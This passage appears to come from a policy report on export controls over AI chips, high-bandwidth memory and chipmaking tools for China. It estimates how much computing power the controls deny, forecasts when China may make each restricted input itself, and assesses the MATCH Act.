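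Two stocks of chips could quickly change this. If Beijing allowed in the 600,000 H200s reported to be in Hong Kong, they would add two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's 2026 output. Chinese companies have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards. If each card is below the 4,800 TPP limit, it has at most 0.3 of an H100's performance, but together the cards could amount to 900,000 H100-equivalents once delivered.

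Smuggling is larger and harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that about a quarter of the trade is detected, and it gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each handles, and gives a median of about 700,000.

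About 480,000 of the total arrived in 2025 (interval 190,000 to 1.3 million), up from 159,000 in 2024. No comparable estimate exists for 2026, so the 2025 figure and its interval are the best available substitute. The flow may have fallen since then, because several large smuggling operations have been broken up.

Rented computing power may be larger still. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's AI computing power by more than 60 per cent. Converting this to H100-equivalents requires an estimate of China's total stock. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies a stock of about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses demand for AI services in China to estimate a minimum of 558,000, or 2.8 million if the chips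 are busy only a fifth of the time. If the stock is 2 million, a 60 per cent increase would add 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

That figure measures capacity in use, which was built up over several years, while forgone compute for 2026 concerns only capacity added that year. The calculation below assumes that half of the capacity in use, 600,000 H100-equivalents, was new in 2026. The November 2026 rule on remote access came too late to change much that year.

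Smuggling and renting both began before the HBM control, because Chinese firms could not buy the best Nvidia chips. At most, the control could explain the growth in smuggling since 2024 (about 320,000 H100-equivalents a year), the new rentals and the few H200s, which total about 1 million H100-equivalents. Even this is generous, because Epoch AI attributes part of the growth in smuggling to the American licence requirement for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China. The middle column in the table assumes, without direct evidence, that the control caused half of the 1 million, and uses the midpoint of the two cases for Huawei's output.

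| Millions of H100-equivalents in 2026 | Smallest effect | Middle | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend output without the HBM control | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Ascend output with it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Lost domestic output | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Replaced from abroad because of the control | 0.7 or more | 0.5 | 0 |
| Net forgone compute | 0 | 1.3 | 2.9 |

The middle figure would mean that the HBM control reduced China's computing power by about one and a half times what Huawei produced that year. A reduction of zero is possible but unlikely, because about three-quarters of the growth in smuggling and renting would have to result from a shortage of Ascends. Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips regardless of any such shortage, and Epoch AI notes that they still use them when they can get them.

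The ban on finished chips needs a separate calculation, in which all smuggled chips and rentals count as replacements. McGuire writes that Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China before the controls. The same share of its 2026 output would be 4.6 million to 5.8 million H100-equivalents. If Chinese production is held constant, subtracting the imports, smuggled chips and new rentals leaves a net loss of roughly 2.6 million to 4.9 million. A share of revenue is only a crude guide to a share of computing power, and large deliveries of RTX cards would reduce the loss.

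The losses from the two controls cannot be added together. Chinese companies that could buy 5 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia would want fewer Ascends, and in 2026 both kinds of chip would have needed HBM from the same three sold-out suppliers.

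## How long allied dominance will last at each stage

The estimates of forgone compute cover a single year. Over a decade, the effect of a control depends on when China can make the restricted input itself, and that could take ten years longer at some stages than at others.

### What makes a stage hard to replace

In the ranking below, allied dominance of a stage ends when Chinese firms can supply most of what China's AI chip makers need at that stage, in volume and at roughly the standard allied firms offered in 2026. Comparing Chinese firms with the allied standard of each later year would give later dates, because allied firms keep improving.

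Six facts about a stage help predict when allied dominance will end. The number of successful suppliers shows how hard the product is to make. China's current market share shows whether its firms have customers, whose feedback they need to improve. Analysts measure how many years China is behind by finding when an allied firm reached the level of the best Chinese product. The other three facts are dependence on specialised parts, tacit knowledge (skill that engineers gain by practice and cannot fully write down) and the gap between a working sample and volume production.

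That last gap causes much of the confusion about China's progress, because announcements usually concern samples. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* reports that SMEE, a Shanghai lithography firm founded in 2002, has sold almost no units of its machine for the old 90-nanometre process. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics, not industrial engineers, had tested the country's machines, and that no chipmaker had dared to run one in its fab. Yet CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* recounts that a 2015 government roadmap had called for Chinese firms to supply half of the 90-nanometre machines before 2020. The same roadmap set deadlines of 2025 for immersion DUV machines and 2030 for EUV.

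### EUV lithography

Nikon and Canon once dominated lithography, but only ASML succeeded with EUV. Each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components and costs $200 million to $300 million, and ASML makes only about 70 a year, according to The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*. China cannot easily buy the main parts elsewhere. A subsidiary of the German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors exclusively for ASML. ASML bought Cymer, which makes its light sources, in 2013.

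A laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* (2025). Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines, and it fills nearly a whole factory floor. The prototype generates EUV light, but its optics are less accurate and consistent than those from Zeiss, according to Jacobs in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The government's target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. In August 2026, James still described it in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* as a prototype that had produced no chips.

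In October, Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The same month, Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, unveiled a prototype light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. The light source's reported performance is far below what a commercial machine needs, according to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026). Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that a South Korean firm, Esol, could also claim to have built an EUV light source and printed a pattern with it, but that this meant little for commercial production.

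Forecasts of Chinese EUV differ by more than a decade, partly because they refer to different milestones.

| Who | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis | A "pre-commercial" machine | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | A commercial light source | 2029 to 2031 |
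| UBS, an investment bank | An EUV machine | Unlikely before about 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale production of 5-nanometre chips | 2037 to 2044 |

Patel's forecast is compatible with the previous one. ASML had arguably pre-commercial EUV machines from 2006, but chipmakers did not use its EUV machines for commercial production until 2019.

AI Futures Project derived its dates from ASML's history in two ways. The first measures how long the whole industry took. A research consortium began commercial EUV development in 1997, and TSMC started making 5-nanometre chips with ASML's machines 23 years later, in 2020. The same interval would end in 2038 if China began in 2015, or in 2044 if its serious effort began only in 2021. The second method starts from the Shenzhen prototype, which resembles ASML's demonstration models of 2006 or 2008. Those models came 14 or 12 years before TSMC's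 5-nanometre production, so counting from 2025 gives a date between 2037 and 2039.

Both methods rely on ASML, the one company that succeeded, so they may underestimate how long China will need. They may also overestimate it, because China has less to discover than ASML did. ASML tried xenon before settling on tin droplets as its light source, and Chinese engineers can skip that step. They can also hire people who have done the work before. Members of the Shenzhen project said the prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML staff. A Chinese state fund also plans to invest $48 billion in chips and explicitly targets lithography. If China needed only half the time ASML took to get from demonstration models to commercial production, it would reach commercial production in 2031 or 2032.

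Money and former employees help less with the supply chain, which for ASML includes some 5,100 firms. A delay in any essential part delays the whole machine. For example, Chinese producers have less than 1 per cent of the market for the kinds of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, that DUV machines use, and they have barely begun research on the kind for EUV. If a Chinese EUV machine needed Japanese photoresist, China would still be exposed to a control on photoresist.

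ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind, and Goldman Sachs has put the gap at about 20 years, according to Tom's Hardware's *China injects tens of billions of dollars in chipmaking tools*. In 2021 Khan expected China to need at least a decade and thought it might never succeed. To succeed before 2030, China would therefore have to move several times faster than ASML did, with weaker suppliers.

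### Immersion DUV lithography

Immersion DUV machines hold a layer of very pure water above the wafer to focus the light more sharply. With multipatterning, they can produce 7-nanometre chips. ASML has 98.7 per cent of the market for these machines. China made its 7-nanometre chips on ASML machines that its fabs had stockpiled, as CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* points out, so Chinese-made machines matter mainly for building more capacity.

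Chinese firms planned to make about five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML shipped 131 in 2025, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, so 20 a year is less than half its import rate in that period. The Chinese machines are also less reliable and contain critical foreign parts, mostly from Japan. Outsiders don't know how fast they work. In 2021 Khan cited an expectation that SMEE's planned immersion machine would process less than a third as many wafers as the leading models. If the new machines were equally slow, 20 of them would process about as many wafers as seven from ASML.

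UBS expects China to reach high-volume production of immersion machines between 2028 and 2031, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). AI Futures Project expects them to be in large-scale commercial use for 7-nanometre chips between 2032 and 2038. The two forecasts conflict less than they seem. The most advanced Chinese machine that AI Futures Project identified is Yuliangsheng's prototype for 28-nanometre chips, which resembles ASML's models of 2007. ASML needed another eight years to produce a machine suited to 7 nanometres, and TSMC began commercial production at that level three years later. A Chinese firm could therefore build dozens of machines a year by 2030, as UBS expects, and still not have one that SMIC would choose for its best chips.

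Toolmakers find many faults only when a fab runs real wafers, so SMIC's willingness to use domestic machines is important. SMIC has tested a Yuliangsheng machine, but the scale of the test is unclear. As long as SMIC can use an ASML machine, choosing the Chinese one will mean lower output and fewer working chips. A complete cut-off from ASML would give SMIC more reason to accept those losses and help its domestic supplier improve.

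### Etching, deposition and inspection tools

Allied dominance is weaker in the machines that deposit and etch films. Several firms in the United States and Japan make these machines, which suggests that newcomers can learn to make them too. The Chinese firm Naura is already among the world's ten largest makers of chip equipment by revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs admit fragmentation is undermining the country's ASML alternative*. AMEC, another Chinese firm, claims that fabs can use its tools for 5-nanometre chips.

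In 2023 Chinese firms supplied 3.2 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment of all kinds. Their share of purchases in China was 9.6 per cent according to CSIS and 15 per cent according to the research firm Bernstein, and nearly all of it was for older processes. In 2025 China could meet about 15 per cent of its needs in advanced etching and 5 to 10 per cent of its needs in deposition, according to *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025). If these shares doubled every two years, Chinese firms would meet half of the country's needs in etching by about 2029 and in deposition by about 2031.

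James reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell KLA in etching and deposition. This is weak evidence that they have caught up, since KLA's main business is inspection. Advertised specifications are weak evidence too, because a tool can etch one perfect hole in a demonstration and still be too slow or inconsistent for a fab. For memory, the holes may have to be 40 to 60 times as deep as they are wide, and a wafer has trillions of them. Chinese toolmakers have lost legal access to American parts since 2022, and a Chinese-branded tool may still depend on foreign components.

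Inspection tools look for defects and check that each layer lines up with the one below. A fab without good inspection tools takes longer to find out why its chips fail, so an allied lead in inspection also slows China's progress in logic and memory. In 2021 Khan listed several kinds of inspection tool as chokepoints. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, which draws on interviews with industry executives, includes measurement among the areas where China has domestic alternatives. SiCarrier, a toolmaker with links to Huawei, is also thought to be developing inspection tools. This evidence does not show that Chinese tools can find the smallest defects on a 7-nanometre wafer at production speed, so any estimate of when allied dominance in inspection will end is more uncertain than the estimates for etching.

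### Leading-edge logic

SMIC still makes most of its advanced chips at around 7 nanometres, a level TSMC reached in 2018. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead through 2030, because SMIC cannot go beyond the equivalent of 5 nanometres without better lithography. SMIC could use more multipatterning, but every extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error. The Korea Herald reports that Chinese firms claim to be near 3 nanometres using this method, although an industry official told the paper that it isn't economical.

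Huawei hopes to get round the limit by stacking one logic die on another, which it calls LogicFolding. It introduced the method in a phone chip in October 2026 and plans to first use it in an Ascend chip in 2030. Huawei reports 238 million transistors per square millimetre for the folded phone chip, slightly more than TSMC's 224 million, but it counts the transistors in both layers against the area of one. Stacking makes a chip denser without getting more transistors out of each wafer, so it does little to help a country that is short of wafers.

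Stacking is also much harder with large dies. Epoch AI assumes that 70 per cent of Huawei's phone dies work, so both dies would work in about half of all pairs (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). At the same defect rate, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, and both would work in little more than 1 per cent of pairs. Huawei can avoid some of this waste by testing dies before bonding them or by using smaller ones. It also has to cool a chip that draws hundreds of watts, compared with about ten for a phone chip.

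Allied dominance in logic will therefore probably last about as long as the lead in EUV. It could end a few years earlier if Huawei learns to stack large dies cheaply, or later if SMIC needs more time to master the new machines.

### High-bandwidth memory

HBM combines several difficult steps, and CXMT is at a different point in each. The first is the memory node, the process generation that sets the size of the DRAM cells. In 2025 CXMT was making 1z, three generations behind the leaders' 1γ (one-gamma). Zakaria considers 1z good enough for HBM up to HBM3. Micron reached 1β, the generation before 1γ, with DUV machines alone and used EUV for only one layer of 1γ. Zakaria therefore expects CXMT to reach 1β without EUV but stall at 1γ, which would make HBM4E and later generations difficult. CXMT says its latest process already prints features with a half-pitch of 11.95 nanometres using quadruple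 patterning. According to Tom's Hardware, the analysis firm TechInsights measured 14.8 nanometres on the previous process but has not yet examined the new one.

The second step is to etch holes through each die and fill them with metal to form the vertical connections. The holes are 3 to 5 micrometres wide and less than 100 deep. AMEC advertises a tool that can etch holes as narrow as 1 micrometre, and Zakaria doesn't expect this step to hold CXMT back.

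The stack also needs a base die, which routes data in and out. From HBM4 onwards, the best base dies are made with an advanced logic process, so China's weakness in logic affects its memory too. CXMT could instead use a memory process, as Micron did for HBM4, but this would reduce bandwidth by an estimated 10 per cent. It could also use a 12-nanometre logic process, but the die would use more power.

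Stacking depends more on practice than on any one machine. SK Hynix heats the whole stack at once to join the dies, then fills the gaps with a moulding compound that carries heat away. It spent years developing the compound with the Japanese firm NAMICS and has an exclusive deal for it. CXMT is reportedly adopting the same method. It will have to learn to keep thin dies from warping, and will probably have to develop a compound with a Chinese supplier.

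A memory maker tests each die before stacking, because one bad die can ruin the whole stack, and tests the finished stack too. If the first test missed faults in 2 per cent of the dies, about 22 per cent of twelve-die stacks would contain a bad one (1 − 0.98¹²). Customers are also strict about reliability because memory faults are the most common cause of failure in AI chips.

By late 2026 CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers and was preparing limited production. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips met specifications, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, The Standard reported. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. CXMT's version will probably also cost more than the foreign product.

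Samsung was selling HBM4 by July 2026 and had shipped samples of HBM4E. CXMT is one generation behind HBM4 if its memory counts as HBM3E, and two if it counts as HBM3, whose performance it matches. Epoch AI puts the gap at two generations.

CXMT has moved faster with samples than with volume production. In late 2025 Zakaria placed it at HBM2, and some experts doubted that its HBM3 yield would exceed 40 per cent before the second half of 2026. A year later it had samples of the next generation, but its yield was still below that level. Huawei seems to expect further progress, since the bandwidth it plans for its late-2028 chip requires memory between HBM3E and HBM4. Even if yields rise quickly, CXMT has to add enough capacity to supply Huawei and its competitors. A reasonable range for HBM3E is therefore 2028 to 2031, while HBM4E could take until China has EUV machines.

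### Advanced packaging

China is closer to supplying itself in packaging than at any other stage. Firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have done outsourced assembly work for decades, which has given them trained staff, large factories and experience handling fragile dies. Joining logic to HBM requires far more precision than packaging an ordinary chip, but many of the basic operations are the same. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, half of them with HBM, suggests China has already moved from samples to volume production.

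China also has some of the newer skills. YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash memory, uses hybrid bonding in its products, and Samsung licensed YMTC's bonding patents in February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Leading foreign chipmakers rarely license such technology from Chinese ones. Chinese fabs can still import most of the tools for hybrid bonding, and Naura unveiled its own bonding machine in March 2026. Flash memory is an easier product than logic, though, because it runs cooler and tolerates defects.

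Allied firms lead in the size and yield of chip packages. A lithography machine can print a die of at most about 850 square millimetres in one exposure. TSMC plans packages 5.5 times that area in 2026, 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028. Huawei will need larger packages too. If the standard is TSMC's planned 2026 package, allied dominance in packaging may end by 2029. TSMC will probably still make the largest packages after that, with fewer failures.

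### Durability and the current limit

Allied dominance is likely to last longest in EUV lithography, but EUV doesn't limit the number of AI chips China can make in 2026. SMIC can print Ascend dies on the DUV machines it already owns. An EUV machine would let it make denser dies, but Huawei's best accelerators would still be short of HBM. The stage that limits output can differ from the stage where dominance lasts longest, because the limit depends on current supply and what each chip needs, while lasting dominance depends on how hard the input is to learn to make. A country can get by for years without an input it can't produce, and it can also be short of one it will soon produce, as China is with HBM3E.

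The stage that limits output could later be the one where allied dominance lasts longest. Epoch AI expects the main limit on Huawei's computing power to start shifting from memory to chip performance by 2028, and the lack of EUV holds that performance back. Memory will still matter in 2028, when Nvidia will have an estimated 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers and 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte. HBM could also become a more lasting limit if Chinese designers need HBM4E or its successors while CXMT is still confined to DUV.

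The table ranks the stages from longest to shortest expected dominance. The dates are judgements based on the evidence above, and the confidence level reflects the quality of that evidence. HBM appears twice because CXMT may master the older generation many years before the newer one.

| Stage and standard | China in late 2026 | Dominance probably ends | Confidence | Event that would change the estimate |
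|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines for 5-nanometre chips | Prototype, no reported chips | 2032 to 2044 | Medium | Earlier if a Chinese fab sells chips made on a domestic machine by 2030 |
| Logic at 3 nanometres | Volume production at about 7 nanometres | 2031 to 2044 | Low | Earlier if Huawei can stack large Ascend dies with good yields |
| HBM4E | No known samples | 2030 to 2040 | Low | Earlier if CXMT matches the 1γ generation without EUV |
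| Immersion DUV machines for 7-nanometre chips | About five less capable machines a year | 2030 to 2038 | Medium | Earlier if SMIC adopts them for its best chips; later if Japan withholds parts |
| Inspection tools for advanced fabs | Some products, unproven at 7 nanometres | 2029 to 2036 | Low | Earlier if SMIC or CXMT equips an advanced line with them |
| Etching and deposition tools for advanced fabs | 5 to 15 per cent of its own needs in 2025 | 2028 to 2033 | Medium | Later if toolmakers cannot replace American parts |
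| HBM3E | Samples, with yields of 20 to 30 per cent | 2028 to 2031 | Medium | Earlier if yields pass 50 per cent in 2027; later if they stay below 40 |
| Packaging at 2026 sizes | About 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, half of them with HBM | 2027 to 2029 | Medium | Later if failures rise as Huawei's packages grow |

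## Choosing what to restrict: chips, memory, tools or servicing

A government that knows which stage limits a target's output still has to decide what to restrict there. To limit memory, for example, it can ban sales of HBM, sales of the machines that make HBM, or repairs to machines that a memory maker already owns. These controls take effect at very different speeds and disrupt ordinary trade to different degrees.

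### How soon each control takes effect

A ban on finished accelerators takes effect almost at once, because data centres would have put most of the blocked chips into use within months. A ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can take effect nearly as fast, but stockpiles delay its impact. Huawei was still building accelerators with stockpiled foreign HBM in 2026, more than a year after the ban.

A ban on new tools takes longer to limit output because the installed ones keep working. By one estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, Chinese fabs had at least 340 DUV machines in late 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2023, which implies an increase of about 60 a year. If sales stopped and Chinese toolmakers supplied nothing comparable, fabs would still have 340 machines, compared with 400 after one year and 640 after five if growth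 had continued at that rate.

Restrictions on spare parts and servicing reduce what installed machines can do, but nobody knows how fast. Khan called this effect speculative in 2021 and thought imported tools could take years to fall into disrepair. The table uses two invented rates of decline to show how much the rate matters.

| Control on DUV machines | Capacity lost after one year | Capacity lost after five years |
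|---|---|---|
| No new machines | 15% | 47% |
| No new machines, and installed ones lose 5% of their output a year | 19% | 59% |
| No new machines, and installed ones lose 20% of their output a year | 32% | 83% |

These are losses of lithography capacity, and accelerator output could fall by less.

A servicing ban could also help a Chinese competitor. A pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted by Hindustan Times expects that if ASML stopped servicing its machines, the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography firm that could hire ASML's local staff and take them apart. Photoresists may be a better target for a government that wants to affect existing fabs quickly. Khan compares them to printer ink, because a fab uses them up and has to keep buying more.

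| Control | Takes effect | Probably lasts until | Cost to suppliers | Civilian trade affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Within months | Chinese chips or rented computing power replace imports | High | Commercial AI and cloud services |
| HBM | When stocks run out | 2028 to 2031 for HBM3E | Low during the shortage, higher afterwards | Little |
| New fab tools | Over several years | Around 2030 for etching, possibly the 2040s for EUV | High for DUV, low for EUV | Wide for DUV, little for EUV |
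| Parts and servicing | Over months or years | Chinese technicians and parts replace foreign ones | Moderate | Wide, unless limited to advanced fabs |

### Khan's three options for tools

Khan set out three ways to restrict chipmaking tools. Option 1A covers lithography alone. Each kind of lithography machine suits particular generations of chip, so officials can aim the control fairly precisely. A fab that can't get the right lithography machine also has little reason to buy the other tools for the same production line. The United States would need only the Netherlands and Japan to join.

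Option 1B applies if the Dutch refuse. The United States and Japan would lead controls on other tools, such as inspection machines, ion implanters (which add impurities to silicon to change how it conducts) and atomic layer etchers (which remove material about one layer of atoms at a time). Khan expected this option to be more complicated and to lose its effect sooner, because many of these tools serve several generations of chips and China was closer to making them.

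Option 1C combines the two. The United States would give up some of its own firms' sales, which might persuade the Dutch and Japanese to give up theirs. China would also have to replace many tools at once and couldn't put all its subsidies into lithography.

Whichever option they choose, governments have to set a threshold. Khan estimated what each threshold would cost toolmakers and how expensive the same performance would be with the chips still available to China.

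| Restrict tools for chips at or below | Cost of the chips China could still make, compared with 5-nanometre chips | Chinese tool purchases affected in 2021 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 nanometres | 25 times | $9.6 billion |
| 28 nanometres | 13 times | $7.5 billion |
| 16 nanometres | 5 times | $1.1 billion |
| 5 nanometres | Less than 2 times | None |

The 16-nanometre threshold cost toolmakers about a seventh as much as the 28-nanometre one. But immersion DUV machines can serve both older and more advanced lines, so this threshold works only if fabs don't move machines between them. Khan thought the risk was low because the machines fill rooms, break easily and usually need the supplier's help to install, and he knew of no case of diversion in China. As a precaution, he suggested either requiring inspections or refusing licences to any firm that owned an advanced fab until it sold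 that fab.

Governments have since adopted something close to option 1C, and BIS set the threshold for advanced logic at 16/14 nanometres. The Dutch have kept EUV machines from China since 2019 and restricted the best DUV machines in 2023. BIS added controls on 24 new types of tool in December 2024, according to its slides on the rule. But Chinese fabs could still buy many older immersion machines, and China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024. SMIC uses DUV machines to make Ascend dies, although industry insiders told Hindustan Times that only about 40 per cent of the chips work, compared with the usual 80 per cent.

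Khan advised that China should still be able to buy finished chips for civilian use, so that it would remain dependent on imports, and that only dangerous uses and buyers should be restricted. Washington did nearly the opposite in its October 2022 rule, which restricted the fastest chips for all Chinese buyers.

### What the December 2024 rule covers

The December 2024 rule requires a licence for HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2. This density is a stack's bandwidth in gigabytes a second divided by its area in square millimetres. For example, a stack that moves 440 gigabytes a second and covers 110 square millimetres has a density of 4. Because the measure is relative to area, a supplier can't avoid the control by selling smaller stacks.

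An exception allows some slower HBM to reach China without a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the memory's density must be below 3.3, the seller must have its headquarters in the United States or a close partner country, and the buyer must have designed the chip the memory will go into. Sellers with a parent company in China cannot use the exception.

The HBM entry doesn't cover memory already packaged with a logic die if the package's main function is processing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) assesses that package as a finished chip, so HBM3E can legally enter China in an H200. Under the January 2026 policy, BIS (2026) offers case-by-case review only to chips with a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. But a packager could put HBM beside a logic die too weak to need a licence, using solder that melts easily so that the buyer could remove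 the memory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also gave buyers time to prepare. Its rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters didn't have to comply with the controls on high-bandwidth memory until 31 December.

The rule extends US jurisdiction to a short list of advanced tools going anywhere in China, and to a longer list of tools going to companies with a special footnote on the Entity List. Most of these requirements don't apply to exports from the 33 exempted countries, unless the exporter has a Chinese parent company. Tools on the short list are also exempt when exported from any other country with equivalent controls.

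BIS justified the exemptions by pointing out that these governments belong to international export-control groups and have their own authority to restrict the tools. But they don't have to use that authority. If the Dutch government allows a machine to be sold, the exemption can keep the US rule from blocking the sale.

The most important difference between American and allied rules is in servicing. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, US toolmakers such as KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials are not allowed to service machines in advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are. A fab can therefore lose American support and still keep its lithography machines working.

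### Company lists and country-wide rules

It is hard to decide whom a tool control should cover when a company, such as CXMT, makes both ordinary DRAM and HBM. Under a fab-by-fab rule, CXMT can buy tools for a plant that makes older memory even if it can't buy them for an advanced one. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that supporters of stricter controls worry that Chinese companies will then move the tools. BIS already treats a change of end use within China as a transfer that may need a licence, but it has to detect the change first.

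A company list avoids this problem by covering all of a firm's plants, but the firm can set up a new company. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* notes that Commerce officials evaluate affiliates of listed companies case by case. The same article gives Entity List dates for Huawei (2019), SMIC (2020) and YMTC (2022), but none for CXMT. Listing CXMT would also hinder its production of ordinary DRAM, which American PC makers have begun to buy.

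A country-wide rule works even if officials know nothing about the buyer, but it affects far more trade. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and would need more DUV machines to expand that production. A country-wide ban makes most sense for a tool with few uses outside advanced chips, such as an EUV machine. Company-wide controls suit etching and deposition tools better, because many kinds of fab use them. A government could also restrict CXMT's access to the equipment for stacking and connecting HBM dies, which would do less harm to the company's ordinary memory business.

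### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. The original bill combined both approaches by banning exports of immersion DUV machines and cryogenic etching tools to all of China and restricting five companies by name: SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei. An amendment later dropped the blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools.

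The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 36 votes to 8. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) sets out this procedure:

1. Within 90 days of enactment, and every year after that, officials identify "key chokepoint" tools and the Chinese facilities to restrict.
2. They ask allied supplier countries to restrict those tools throughout China, refuse nearly all exports to the listed facilities and require licences for servicing there.
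3. Within 240 days, they either certify that every ally has done so or give Congress a list of those that haven't. They can extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days.
4. If any ally is on the list, the Commerce Department extends US controls to its exports. It can claim jurisdiction over tools with any controlled American content at all, or restrict the American components inside them.
5. It can lift these controls once the ally adopts its own, but must reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally has materially weakened its rules.

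The bill counts a tool as a chokepoint if no country of concern makes it in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the market leader's product. Officials don't have to show that the tool limits China's output. The bill also covers some tools automatically, including a broad class of lithography machines.

The restricted facilities include those of every Chinese toolmaker, so the bill would restrict the parts China needs to build its own machines. It covers CXMT by referring to an earlier law. Fabs in China that foreign companies already own and run are exempt, as Khan had suggested. The whole act would expire after five years, so its controls would be less permanent than ChinaTalk's phrase "almost immutable" implies.

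The Senate version allows 150 days for negotiations, with an extension of up to 90 days. It also makes the controls conditional on a finding that officials have exhausted diplomacy and that more delay would harm national security. It calls for a policy of refusing licences for servicing at the restricted facilities, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*.

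Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. Negotiators had softened the servicing provision, so toolmakers would need permission to service restricted tools but wouldn't face an outright ban. They hadn't yet released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

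The softer provision's effect depends on how officials judge licence applications. The House text requires licences for servicing too, but it refers to reviewing applications "under the same standard", which could mean the presumption of denial in the preceding clause.

The defence package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track exported AI chips. H200s are a generation older than Blackwell, so the sales ban as described would not cover them.

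The best argument for the MATCH Act is the servicing gap, because American firms have given up servicing work that Dutch and Japanese firms can still do. FDD Action's *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026) supports the bill as a way to close the gap with allied rules. The bill's supporters sometimes claim too much. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast said that without the tools the bill covers, China "can't make their own chips", but China already has hundreds of DUV machines and would go on using them.

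Critics of the MATCH Act say it would raise the price of ordinary chips and cut the revenue that pays for toolmakers' research. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that the restrictions would make China develop competing technology faster. ASML has an obvious interest in that argument, but it is plausible. Still, the broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. The act might speed up that shift, but keeping many DUV sales legal hasn't prevented it.

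Another objection, made in amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, is that fixed deadlines would prevent the president from accepting a partial concession in return for something else. The main example is that the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch to stop an EUV shipment that US law couldn't block. That shows diplomacy can work without a statutory deadline, but the servicing gap has lasted for years under the same approach. The Dutch government opposes the bill, so the bill's effect will depend partly on whether the threat of US controls changes Dutch policy.

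### Choosing for one year and for five

If the goal is to have an effect within a year, a ban on finished chips is the best option. The earlier estimates put its net effect in 2026 at 2.6 million to 4.9 million H100-equivalents, compared with zero to 2.9 million for the HBM control. If a government already bans the best chips, HBM is the next choice, because restricting it costs suppliers little during a shortage and affects few other products. A ban on new tools would have almost no effect within a year.

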